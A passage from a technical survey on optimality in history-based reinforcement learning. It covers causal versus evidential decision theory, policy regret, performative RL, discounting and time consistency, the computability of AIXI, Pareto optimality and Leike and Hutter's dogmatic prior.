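Here $\pi_{t:m}$ is the event that the agent follows π from step t to step m. The causal version treats the next action as an intervention, so the action does not change the agent's beliefs about s, just as it does not change the posterior in the standard theory. The action-evidential version updates on the next action, and the policy-evidential version updates on the whole plan, including choices in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole plan gives the same probabilities as intervening on the next action, so it does not give a fourth version.

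If the opaque box is full with probability ½ and the predictor is 99% accurate, the causal value is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking two. Both evidential versions give $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two.

A second example separates all three versions. With probability ½, the agent has a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can see a doctor, who removes the parasite. If it does not, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill immediately. Petting the kitten adds 1 to the agent's utility, seeing the doctor subtracts 4, and an untreated infection subtracts 10. In the model, infected agents pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2.

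| | causal | action-evidential | policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability of infection after meeting a kitten and not petting it | 1/6 | 1/21 | 1/21 |
| would the agent pet a kitten? | yes | no | no |
| probability of falling ill before meeting a kitten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| value of not seeing the doctor | −4.40 | −4.29 | −3.55 |
| value of seeing the doctor | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The causal agent sees the doctor and would pet a kitten if it met one, since petting does not cause the infection. The action-evidential agent also sees the doctor, but would not pet a kitten because doing so would be evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy now, which lowers its probability of infection from 0.5 to about 0.35, so it does not pay for the doctor.

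Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much reward it earns. By this standard, causal agents do badly in Newcomb's problem and evidential agents do badly in the kitten problem, so they accept neither theory as final. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 931 respondents in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also rejects both theories, on the grounds that neither accurately captures the problem's causal structure.

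Wyeth and Hutter classify their joint-distribution version of AIXI as action-evidential. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* use evidential reasoning to cooperate with copies of themselves. But evidential planning differs from maximizing V(π) over a policy-dependent family. Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, and every deterministic policy has value 0 in the mismatch game.

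### Regret against an opponent that reacts

Comparing single actions can be misleading even in an ordinary environment. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, consider a game in which the loss at round t is a function $f_t(a_{1:t})$ of the player's past and current actions. The usual definition of regret in this field compares the player's loss with that of a constant action *b* by changing only the current action:

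$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f_t(a_{1:t})-f_t(a_{<t},b)\big).$$

This describes a player who secretly plays *b* while the adversary goes on reacting to the original actions. Arora and colleagues replace it with policy regret, in which the adversary reacts to *b* from the start:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f_t(a_{1:t})-f_t(b,\ldots,b)\big).$$

In both cases the regret is the largest value over all constant actions. Ordinary regret in history-based reinforcement learning also compares whole policies from the start.

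Usual regret can be zero while policy regret grows linearly with T. Suppose the loss is 0 in the first round, and in every later round it is 1 if the player's first action was *a* and 0 otherwise. A player who starts with *a* has zero usual regret, because no later change of action would reduce the loss, but has a policy regret of T − 1. For any player, an adversary can penalize a first action the player might take in this way, so no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than T.

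Another adversary defeats EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, by simulating it. In each round, the adversary sets each action's loss to the probability that EXP3 would give that action. EXP3's probabilities become uniform, so its total loss grows in proportion to T, while the total loss of a player who always repeats one action grows more slowly. This adversary is an ordinary environment even though it contains a copy of EXP3's policy, because it simulates EXP3 whoever is playing and so applies the same loss function to every player.

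Better guarantees are possible if the adversary remembers only the last m actions. Arora and colleagues take an existing algorithm and make it repeat each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds, then report the average loss as if the batch were a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary has forgotten everything before it, so the losses are the same as for a player who had always chosen that action. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret is at most

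$$\tau R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. If the algorithm's regret over J batches is √J, then with a million rounds, a memory of one action and batches of 100, the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100, or about 2% of the rounds. For bandits with finitely many actions, policy regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

### Performative reinforcement learning

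In many applications, people adapt to a system after its developers deploy it, and the developers then retrain it on the new data. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models this with an MDP M(π) for each policy π. A policy is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π), the value of π in M(π). It is performatively stable if it is optimal in M(π) with M(π) held fixed. Developers who retrain therefore have no reason to change a stable policy. In a problem with one state, stability is the same as strong ratifiability.

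Mandal and colleagues give a one-state example in which a policy chooses action *a* with probability p and action *b* otherwise. The reward is ½ − cp for *a* and ½ + cp for *b*, where c is a small positive constant. Always choosing *b* is stable and yields ½ per step. Choosing *a* a quarter of the time yields an average of ½ + c/8, because it raises the reward for *b*. This policy is not stable, because *b* has a higher reward than *a* and retraining would make the policy stop choosing *a*.

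Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable policy of a regularized problem, which penalizes the policy for concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty has to be large compared with how strongly the environment responds to changes in behaviour. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends this approach to problems with a linear structure and possibly infinitely many states.

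*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably reaches an optimal policy in polynomial time. The algorithm estimates how V(π) changes when the policy and its environment change together. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy, that every state have a minimum probability of being visited, and that the objective include a strong enough penalty. The policy is optimal for this penalized objective.

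An opponent who chooses a best response may switch abruptly after a tiny change in the policy, so a stable policy may not exist. Drawing a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode can avoid this problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that in supervised learning, the uniform mixture of successively retrained models becomes stable without any assumption about how the data depend on the model.

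*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that this result carries over only partly. A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability weights improvements in each state by how often the deployed policies visit it, so improvements in rarely visited states count for little. Mandal proves that an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities separately in each state approaches local stability at a rate of 1/√T after T deployments, however abruptly the environment responds. But he constructs a problem that has a locally stable mixture but no mixture that is close to globally stable.

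Global stability is approximately attainable if the transition probabilities for different policies are within distance $\epsilon_P$ of each other. The remaining gap is at most of order $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. When the learner sees only trajectories from the policies it deploys, no algorithm can guarantee a gap below the order of $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$.

In Mandal's model, the environment responds to the policy drawn from a mixture, not to the mixture itself, so mixing policies differs from randomizing actions. In the mismatch game, an equal mixture of "always *a*" and "always *b*" gets 0 because the prediction is right every time, while a single policy that tosses a coin gets ½.

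### When the environment computes the agent

All these models still assume that the policy chooses the actions taken. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, drop this assumption in two stages. In the first, the agent's program and memory are part of the environment, which can rewrite them, but a separate machine still runs the program. At each step, the current program $\pi_t$ produces an action and a proposal for the next program. The environment returns the program $\pi_{t+1}$ that actually runs next, and the value equation uses $\pi_{t+1}$ for the rest of the future.

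For example, suppose the player plans to press *b* once and then *a* twice on the slot machine that replaces the player's program after the first *b*. With the earlier reward probabilities of 0.8 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*, the standard formula gives 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.2. Orseau and Ring's equation gives 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, because it evaluates the replacement program from the second step on.

In the second stage the environment also runs the agent's program. The symbol $\pi_t$ now stands for the contents of the agent's part of the environment's memory at step t, and the value is

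$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big(\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big),$$

where ρ is a probability distribution over how these contents develop, u assigns a utility to each sequence of contents, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among those of at most a given length.

The environment distribution, utility function and time weights still determine the value of each initial program. Actions and percepts no longer appear separately, so there is no function ν(e‖a) and no value for taking a different action at a later step. Expectimax takes a maximum at every step, but here the only maximum is over $\pi_1$. Orseau and Ring therefore attribute genuine choice only to the process that selects the initial program, such as its programmers, who are also part of the environment. After the first step,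 $\pi_t$ just describes part of the environment, and the agent's boundary may blur or disappear.

In one example, an agent in the Game of Life has a utility of 1 at each step for as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that protects it for the longest expected time. The program does not have to contain the utility function.

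Once the environment contains the agent's code, no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, but gives every other agent 1. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that solving their equation would require knowing much more about ρ, which represents the universe we live in. Wyeth and Hutter think the model covers all the problems of embedded agents but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

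## Discounting, horizons and the existence of optimal policies

The earlier argument that a best policy exists covered only interactions that end. If the interaction never ends, there are infinitely many policies to compare, and total rewards can be infinite. For example, if one policy gets a reward of 1 at every step and another gets 1 at every second step, both totals are infinite, so we can't use them to rank the first policy higher. The usual solution is to weight the rewards, using weights with a finite sum.

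### Weights and horizons

A discount function is the sequence of weights $\gamma_t$ in the definition of value, and the normalizer $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from step $t$ onward.

Leike defines the ε-effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight is left:

$$H_t(\varepsilon)=\min\{k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Rewards beyond this horizon can change a policy's value by at most ε. The table gives the horizon for ε = 0.01 at two ages.

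| discounting | weight of step t | normalizer | horizon at t = 10 | horizon at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finite lifetime of 2,000 steps | 1 up to step 2,000, then 0 | 2,001 − t | 1,972 | 991 |
| geometric | $0.99^t$ | $100\times 0.99^t$ | 459 | 459 |
| subgeometric | $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | about $2e^{-\sqrt t}$ | about 50 | about 310 |
| power, exponent 2 | $1/(t(t+1))$, nearly $t^{-2}$ | $1/t$ | 990 | 99,000 |

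With geometric discounting, $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t=0.99^k$ whatever the agent's age, and the ratio first drops below 0.01 at k = 459. With the power weights, the ratio is t/(t + k), which reaches 0.01 at k = 99t. The agent with power weights therefore looks further ahead as it gets older, and from step 5 onward it looks further ahead than the geometric agent.

Geometric discounting describes an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step, or money that earns a fixed rate of interest, but someone has to choose the horizon in advance. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, notes that a horizon of five steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that every fixed horizon is too short for some task. He recommends power discounting with exponent 2. The horizon, defined as the number of steps until half the remaining discount weight is left, then equals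 the agent's age. Hutter suggests that people of age k rarely plan more than k years ahead. A growing horizon also gives a learning agent more reason to explore.

### Why an optimal policy exists

Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove in *General Time Consistent Discounting* that every environment has an optimal policy if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum. Their proof uses a distance of $e^{-T}$ between two deterministic policies that first differ at step $T$, so policies that agree for a long time are close.

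This space is compact, meaning every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. There are finitely many histories of each length and finitely many actions after each history, so there are finitely many ways to act in the first t steps. Infinitely many policies in the sequence therefore make the same choices at step 1, infinitely many of those also make the same choices at step 2, and so on. These shared choices define the limit policy.

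Value is also continuous, so nearby policies have similar values. If π and π′ agree at all steps before t, they have the same history distribution up to that point and the same expected rewards. Only the rewards from step t onward can differ, and their total weight is $\Gamma_t$. Measured at the start, therefore,

$$|V_\nu^\pi-V_\nu^{\pi'}|\le\Gamma_t/\Gamma_1,$$

which tends to zero because the weights have a finite sum.

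Some sequence of policies has values that approach the least upper bound on all values. By compactness, a subsequence converges to a policy. By continuity, the value of that policy equals the bound, so the policy is optimal. The argument also covers semimeasures, including AIXI's mixture, because an environment that has stopped gives no further reward.

The continuity step requires both policies to interact with the same ν, so the theorem does not cover the earlier game with a jump.

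### What fails without each condition

Suppose a player can wait or stop at each step. Stopping at step t pays 1 − 1/t once, and all other rewards are 0. (To keep the set of percepts finite, the machine can pay 1 with probability 1 − 1/t and otherwise 0, which gives the same expected rewards.)

Without discounting, there is no best time to stop. Stopping at step 10 is worth 0.9 and stopping at step 100 is worth 0.99, but never stopping is worth 0. The policies "stop at step t" converge to "never stop" as t grows, while their values converge to 1, so value is not continuous. If the payoff at step t has weight $0.9^t$, there is a best time:

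| stop at step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| discounted payoff | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.492 | 0.472 | 0.443 |

The weights do not need a finite sum if the environment makes late rewards small enough. Lattimore and Hutter's general condition is that the maximum expected discounted reward from step t onward, over all policies, tends to zero as t grows. Their earlier conference paper, *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), required only that each policy's own future reward tend to zero. This is too weak, because the undiscounted waiting machine satisfies it but has no optimal policy. The machine satisfies it because no policy gets any reward after it has stopped.

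On this machine, a player can get as close to 1 as desired by waiting long enough. Some other undiscounted problems do not allow even near-optimal play. Suppose stopping at step t gives a reward of 1 at each of the next t steps. The total is t, so whenever the player stops, waiting longer could have raised the total by any amount.

If rewards are unbounded, an optimal policy may also fail to exist, even with discounting. Suppose stopping at step $t$ gives a reward of $(1-1/t)/0.9^t$, and the discount weight is $0.9^t$. The discounted reward is again $1-1/t$, which always increases with $t$, so there is no best time to stop.

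With infinitely many actions, an optimal policy can fail to exist even when there is only one step. For example, if action n gives reward 1 − 1/n, each action is worse than the next. Lattimore and Hutter expect that most of their results would still hold for policies within ε of optimal. Leike suggests looking for weaker conditions than finiteness, such as compact sets of actions and percepts.

The proof also uses the finite number of percepts. If there are infinitely many possible first percepts, let policy n choose *b* at step 2 after percept n and *a* in all other cases. Any two of these policies differ at step 2, so no subsequence converges in the distance defined above. An optimal policy still exists if the number of percepts is countable and the other conditions hold. After each history, the agent can choose an action with the highest optimal value because there are finitely many actions.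 A policy that does this at every step attains the optimal value because the weights have a finite sum.

### Time consistency

An agent that plans again at every step may abandon its earlier plan even if it has learned nothing new. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at step k gives to the reward at step t. Lattimore and Hutter call these weights time consistent if, in every environment, the policies that are optimal for the agent at one step are also optimal for it at every other step. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a constant $\alpha_k>0$ with

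$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

If the equation holds, moving from step 1 to step k multiplies the weights of all remaining rewards by the same constant. This does not change which policies have the highest value, so the weights are time consistent.

To prove the converse, suppose the agent must choose between a reward of r at step $t_1$ and a reward of 1 at a later step $t_2$. An agent with weights d prefers the earlier reward when $r\,d_{t_1}>d_{t_2}$, or equivalently when r exceeds $d_{t_2}/d_{t_1}$. If this ratio differs between step 1 and step k, then for any r between the two ratios the agent prefers one reward at step 1 and the other at step k. (If r is greater than 1, both rewards can be scaled down.) Time consistency therefore requires all such ratios to stay the same, which makes the weights proportional. If a weight is zero at only one of steps 1 and k, the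 agent values that reward at one step but not the other, which is also inconsistent.

Any fixed sequence $\gamma_t$ meets the condition, because dividing by $\Gamma_k$ scales all remaining weights equally. Power discounting is therefore consistent when the weights depend on the date t. If they depend only on the delay t − k, consistency requires the ratio between successive weights to be the same at every delay, so only geometric discounting is consistent. The economist Robert Strotz proved this for continuous time in 1955.

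Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to model people's choices, depends on the delay until a reward and is time-inconsistent. Suppose that money n days away has weight 1/(1 + 0.2n). Then $100 in 30 days is worth 100/7 ≈ 14.3 now and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/7.2 ≈ 15.3, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/1.2 ≈ 91.7, so it takes the $100. Lattimore and Hutter report that many people reverse their preference between these two options in the same way.

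Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward. Suppose an agent on the waiting machine gives equal weight to the current reward and the next one, and ignores all later rewards. At step t it can get 1 − 1/t by stopping now or 1 − 1/(t + 1) by stopping at the next step. It therefore waits, makes the same choice at every later step, and never stops. A program that searches a game tree to a fixed depth has the same kind of moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter think such programs rarely fail seriously, presumably because most games do not reward delay in this way.

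Small inconsistencies cause only a limited loss. Lattimore and Hutter bound this loss by adding up the changes in the weights from each step to the next. The loss is the value of the plan optimal at step 1 minus the value of the agent's actual behaviour, both measured with the step-1 weights. Rounding errors in the weights therefore have little effect. For an agent with weights $0.99^t$ that looks only 459 steps ahead, the bound is less than 1% of the total weight.

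An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game and look for a policy from which no single self would want to deviate, given what the others do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a policy exists under their conditions, but it need not be unique. On the waiting machine, an agent that looks two steps ahead should wait if its next self will stop, and stop if its next self will wait. From step 2 onward, it can settle on stopping at even steps or at odd steps, and the two plans give different rewards. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* applies the same approach to MDPs in which the discount factor changes over time.

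*Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) tests the theory in AIXIjs, a platform for simulating history-based agents. In a simple MDP, an agent that knew the environment behaved as expected under geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting.

### Average reward

An alternative to discounting is to maximize the long-run average reward,

$$U=\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{r_1+\cdots+r_m}{m}.$$

Average reward treats all steps equally and needs no choice of horizon, but it ignores the rewards from any finite number of steps. On the waiting machine, every policy has an average reward of 0, because the contribution of a single payoff to the average tends to 0. If stopping at step t gave a reward of 1 − 1/t at every later step, the average would be 1 − 1/t, and there would again be no best time to stop.

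Letting the geometric factor γ approach 1 does not help either. On the original waiting machine, the best time to stop is step 4 for γ = 0.9 and step 32 for γ = 0.999. The best stopping time grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so the limiting policy never stops and receives no reward.

The average may also have no limit. Suppose the rewards come in alternating runs of ones and zeros, each twice as long as the run before: 1, then 0, 0, then 1, 1, 1, 1, and so on. The average keeps moving between about ⅓ and ⅔. Hutter compares the average with the discounted value of the rewards from step k onward, as k grows. He proves that, for any bounded rewards and any weights that never increase, the two limits are equal if both exist.

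Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the horizon grows. Hutter measures the horizon by the ratio $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$. If this ratio grows at least in proportion to k, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to k, the average has a limit whenever the discounted value does. With power discounting it grows in proportion to k, so either both limits exist or neither does.

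Geometric discounting has a fixed horizon, so the discounted value can keep changing even when the average reward converges. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … the average converges to ½, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted value alternates between 0.526 just before a 1 and 0.474 just before a 0. If the runs of ones and zeros have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the average still converges to ½. But at the start of a long run, rewards after that run have almost no weight under geometric discounting, so the value is nearly 1 before a long run of ones and nearly 0 before a long run of zeros. Under power discounting with exponent 2, the value converges to ½.

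### Computing an optimal policy

The existence theorem does not show how to find the policy. For a known, computable environment that never stops, a program can approximate the optimal value by planning only as far as the effective horizon. Leike and Hutter (2017) use this in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* to show that a policy within ε of optimal is computable if the weights are computable too.

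An exactly optimal policy is harder to compute because two actions may have the same value. On the waiting machine with γ = 0.99, stopping at step 10 and stopping at step 11 both have value $0.9\times 0.99^{10}$, or about 0.814. A program that computes the two values to more and more decimal places never finds a difference, but cannot rule out that one will appear later. In this example, algebra shows that the values are equal, but no general algorithm can decide whether two computable numbers are equal.

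AIXI is not computable. Suppose a program could compute its policy. AIXI's environment class would then contain an environment μ that runs this program, gives reward 0 while the agent's actions match the program's, and gives reward 1 forever after the first mismatch. In μ, AIXI would learn to expect a value close to 0 from its own policy. But μ predicts every percept correctly, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ), and a deviation always has an expected value of at least w(μ). AIXI would therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

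Limit computability is a weaker requirement. A policy is limit computable if, for each history, a program can keep revising its choice of action and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that a theoretical ideal should at least be limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything that is not. They identify ties and the iterative definition of value as two obstacles for AIXI.

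AIXI's optimal values are limit computable, since a program can produce estimates that converge to them. The estimates can rise and fall because they are ratios of rising approximations. If two actions are tied, their estimates can keep changing order, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may never settle on one.

Leike and Hutter conclude that exact AIXI is not limit computable, but their proof concerns a specially constructed mixture of environments and an agent that must choose action α whenever α and β are tied. To follow this rule, the agent has to solve a problem that is not limit computable. The difficulty comes from the tie-breaking rule, because β is always optimal in that mixture and an agent that always chose β would be trivial to compute. For AIXI's own mixture, they prove only that the exact policy is incomputable and that it would be limit computable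 with a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program halts.

Accepting slightly suboptimal actions removes the problem of ties. Suppose the program changes its choice only when another action's estimated value is higher by more than some margin. Once the estimates have nearly converged, each change must improve the action's value by a minimum amount, so the program changes its choice only finitely many times. The value of its final choice is within the margin of the best action's value. If the margin at step t is $\varepsilon/2^t$, the losses over all steps add up to at most ε. An ε-optimal version of AIXI is therefore limit computable if it uses the recursive value.

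The recursive value counts each reward as soon as it is received. If rewards are non-negative, planning one step further therefore never lowers the estimate, so a program can approach the expected total reward from below. The iterative value, which Hutter used in his 2005 book, counts only histories that continue forever. Planning further can lower this estimate, because a history that has collected many rewards may turn out to end.

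For example, suppose a machine runs an infinite list of searches one after another and gives a reward of 1 each time a search succeeds. If a search never succeeds, the machine runs it forever and outputs nothing more. The recursive value includes the rewards given before that search. The iterative value is positive only if every search on the list succeeds, and whether they all succeed is in general not limit computable. Leike and Hutter use environments of this kind to show that, for some universal machines, no ε-optimal version of iterative AIXI is limit computable if ε is small enough.

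| agent, with an infinite horizon | exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| knows a computable environment that never stops | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with recursive value | limit computable with a halting oracle | limit computable |
| AIXI with iterative value | limit computable with a stronger oracle | limit computable with a halting oracle |

The stronger oracle can determine whether a program halts even if that program uses a halting oracle. The entries are upper bounds, so some of these policies may be easier to compute. With a finite lifetime, iterative and recursive AIXI have the same upper bounds.

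## Pareto optimality, Bayes optimality and their dependence on the prior

Under the conditions of the previous section, every environment has an optimal policy. But the agent does not know which environment it is in, and usually no single policy is optimal in all the environments it considers possible. With the two slot machines, for example, always pressing *a* is best in environment 1 and always pressing *b* is best in environment 2. Theorists have therefore looked for definitions of optimality that apply to a whole class of environments.

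### Pareto optimality

One policy dominates another if its value at the start is at least as high in every environment of the class and higher in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. The table gives the expected total reward of four two-step plans for the slot machines.

| plan | environment 1 | environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| always *a* | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| always *b* | 1.2 | 1.2 |
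| *a*, then *a* again if it paid, otherwise *b* | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| *a*, then *b* if it paid, otherwise *a* again | 1.44 | 0.69 |

The last plan reads the evidence backwards, and the third plan dominates it. None of the first three plans dominates another.

Hutter proves that a Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi^*$ is always Pareto optimal. Suppose some policy π dominated it. Then, with all values taken at the start,

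$$\begin{aligned}
V_\xi^\pi&=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi&&(1)\ \dagger\\
&>\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^{\pi_\xi^*}&&(2)\\
&=V_\xi^{\pi_\xi^*}&&(3)\ \dagger\\
&\ge V_\xi^\pi,&&(4)
\end{aligned}$$

which is a contradiction. Lines 1 and 3 use the linearity of value. Line 2 holds because π is never worse and is better in at least one environment, and every environment has positive weight. Line 4 holds because $\pi_\xi^*$ has the highest value in the mixture.

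The daggers again mark the external policy assumption, which is needed because the sums in lines 1 and 2 must have the same weights w(ν), although they belong to different policies. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is always right, the weights depend on the policy, and the policy with the highest value is not Pareto optimal. The two environments are "opaque box full" and "opaque box empty". With the earlier prizes, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one box in each environment, so it dominates. But a one-boxer always faces the full box and a two-boxer the empty one, so taking one box has the higher value.

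### In a large class, every policy is Pareto optimal

The backward plan is not Pareto optimal in the class of two slot machines, but it becomes Pareto optimal if we add a third machine that pays 1 at the first step whatever the player does, and at the second step pays 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*. The backward plan gets 2 on this machine, while the plan that dominated it gets 1. Any policy that gets 2 must press *b* after a first reward of 1, and the backward plan has the highest value in environment 1 among all policies that do so, so no policy dominates it in the larger class.

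Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the same thing happens to every policy once the class contains all computable environments. Suppose π′ dominates π, and both are deterministic. Since their values differ somewhere, there is a history that both can reach and after which they choose different actions, with some discount weight still to come. Let h′ be a shortest such history, let k be the step that follows it, and let α be the action that π takes there. The environment μ first produces the percepts $e'_1,\ldots,e'_{k-1}$ of h′ and then responds only to the action at step k:

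$$\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=1\quad\text{for}\quad e_t=\begin{cases}e'_t&\text{if } t<k,\\(0,1)&\text{if } t\ge k\text{ and }a_k=\alpha,\\(0,0)&\text{if } t\ge k\text{ and }a_k\ne\alpha.\end{cases}$$

The second number in each pair is the reward, so μ pays 1 forever after α and 0 forever after any other action. Both policies collect the same rewards before step k. From then on π gets every reward and π′ gets none, so

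$$V_\mu^\pi-V_\mu^{\pi'}=\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}>0.$$

With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9 and a split at step 3, the gap is 0.81. This contradicts the assumption that π′ is at least as good as π in every environment.

Leike extends the theorem to randomized policies. For these, α is an action that π is more likely to choose than π′ is, and we can let μ also give reward 0 forever if an earlier action differs from the one in h′. The gap is then multiplied by the probability that π takes the actions in h′ and by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of α.

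The environment μ is computable even if π is not, because a program for it only has to store one finite history and one action. It is also a POMDP with finitely many states, so the theorem holds for environment classes much smaller than AIXI's.

μ has no access to the policy, unlike Orseau and Ring's environment that detects an agent's code, and it satisfies all the standard assumptions. The proof works because the class of all computable environments contains every way of assigning outcomes to actions. After any history, and for any action that a policy does not take there, some environment in the class is consistent with that history and makes the action lead to the worst possible future. A policy that improves on π in some environments has to act differently from π after some history, and the class contains an environment where that different action leads to the worst possible future.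 On the two slot machines, by contrast, *b* pays with probability 0.6 after every history, so pressing it cannot lead to a severe loss in any environment in that class.

### Three names for one condition

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition only. In practice, one might accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many others. He therefore also defined balanced Pareto optimality, which requires that for every other policy π′,

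$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\big(V_\nu^\pi-V_\nu^{\pi'}\big)\ge 0.$$

If π′ does worse than π in only one environment λ, by an amount d, it can gain at most d·w(λ)/w(η) in any other environment η. Under AIXI's prior, a loss of 0.0005 in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe could therefore allow a gain of up to about 0.5 in one that takes 20 bits, but a loss of 0.5 in the 20-bit environment could allow a gain of at most about 0.0005 in the 10-bit one.

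Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a closely related measure in 2007. They understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score a policy by its weighted average value:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi.$$

Their original version covers computable environments, weights each environment $\nu$ by $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and uses no explicit discounting. The score lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every policy, because the class contains an environment that always yields 1 and another that always yields 0.

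By linearity, $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)$ equals $V_\xi^\pi$, and the sum in the definition of balanced Pareto optimality equals $V_\xi^\pi-V_\xi^{\pi'}$. A policy is therefore balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence, and exactly when it is Bayes optimal at the start. (Leike's definition of Bayes optimality also requires the highest value after every later history, including those the policy never reaches.) *From AGI to ASI* accordingly describes AIXI as the upper bound of the intelligence measure by definition, which holds only if the agent and the measure use the same prior.

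### The dogmatic prior

A small change to the prior can stop an agent from exploring. Add to the two slot machines a third environment in which *b* pays as usual, but the first press of *a* ends all reward forever. Give it a prior weight of 0.15, and divide the rest equally between environments 1 and 2. A player who always presses *b* expects an average reward of 0.6. A player who presses *a* and does not end all reward can expect an average of at most 0.7, even if the first press revealed the environment, because the best averages in environments 1 and 2 are 0.8 and 0.6. Pressing *a* is therefore worth at most 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, so the Bayes-optimal player never presses it, however far ahead it looks. In environment 1, this player averages 0.2 less reward per step than the best policy.

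The player never corrects the mistake, because it only presses *b* and all three environments give the same probabilities to the outcomes of *b*. The weight of the third environment is therefore still 0.15 after a million steps, although a single reward from *a* would rule that environment out.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior does this to AIXI for any computable deterministic policy π. Let ρ be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. For a small ε > 0, the new mixture, in the form Leike uses, is

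$$\xi'=\varepsilon\,\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho.$$

Every environment keeps at least ε times its old weight, so ξ′ still gives positive weight to the whole class. While the agent follows π, ρ and ξ assign the same probability to everything it perceives. The posterior weight of ρ is therefore

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi'(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}=1-\varepsilon,$$

the same as at the start. After any history h consistent with π, the two options compare as follows:

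$$\text{follow }\pi:\ \ V_{\xi'}^\pi(h)=V_\xi^\pi(h),\qquad \text{deviate: at most }\ \varepsilon\times 1+(1-\varepsilon)\times 0=\varepsilon.$$

As long as the agent expects a value greater than ε from following π, the action π prescribes is the only optimal one.

Leike and Hutter's example is a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π predicts only every third bit correctly, a dogmatic AIXI will follow π and get an average reward of ⅓, while random guessing gets ½. The threat fails if the agent maximizes only the next reward. It then learns to expect almost no reward at the steps where π is wrong, so it has no reason to follow π there.

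The construction requires a class of environments in which a single action can ruin all future rewards. Leike gives ergodic MDPs as an exception, because in them the agent can always return to every state. If the horizon keeps growing, a Bayesian agent whose prior covers only ergodic MDPs eventually acts optimally, whatever weights the prior gives them.

### Intelligence scores under different priors

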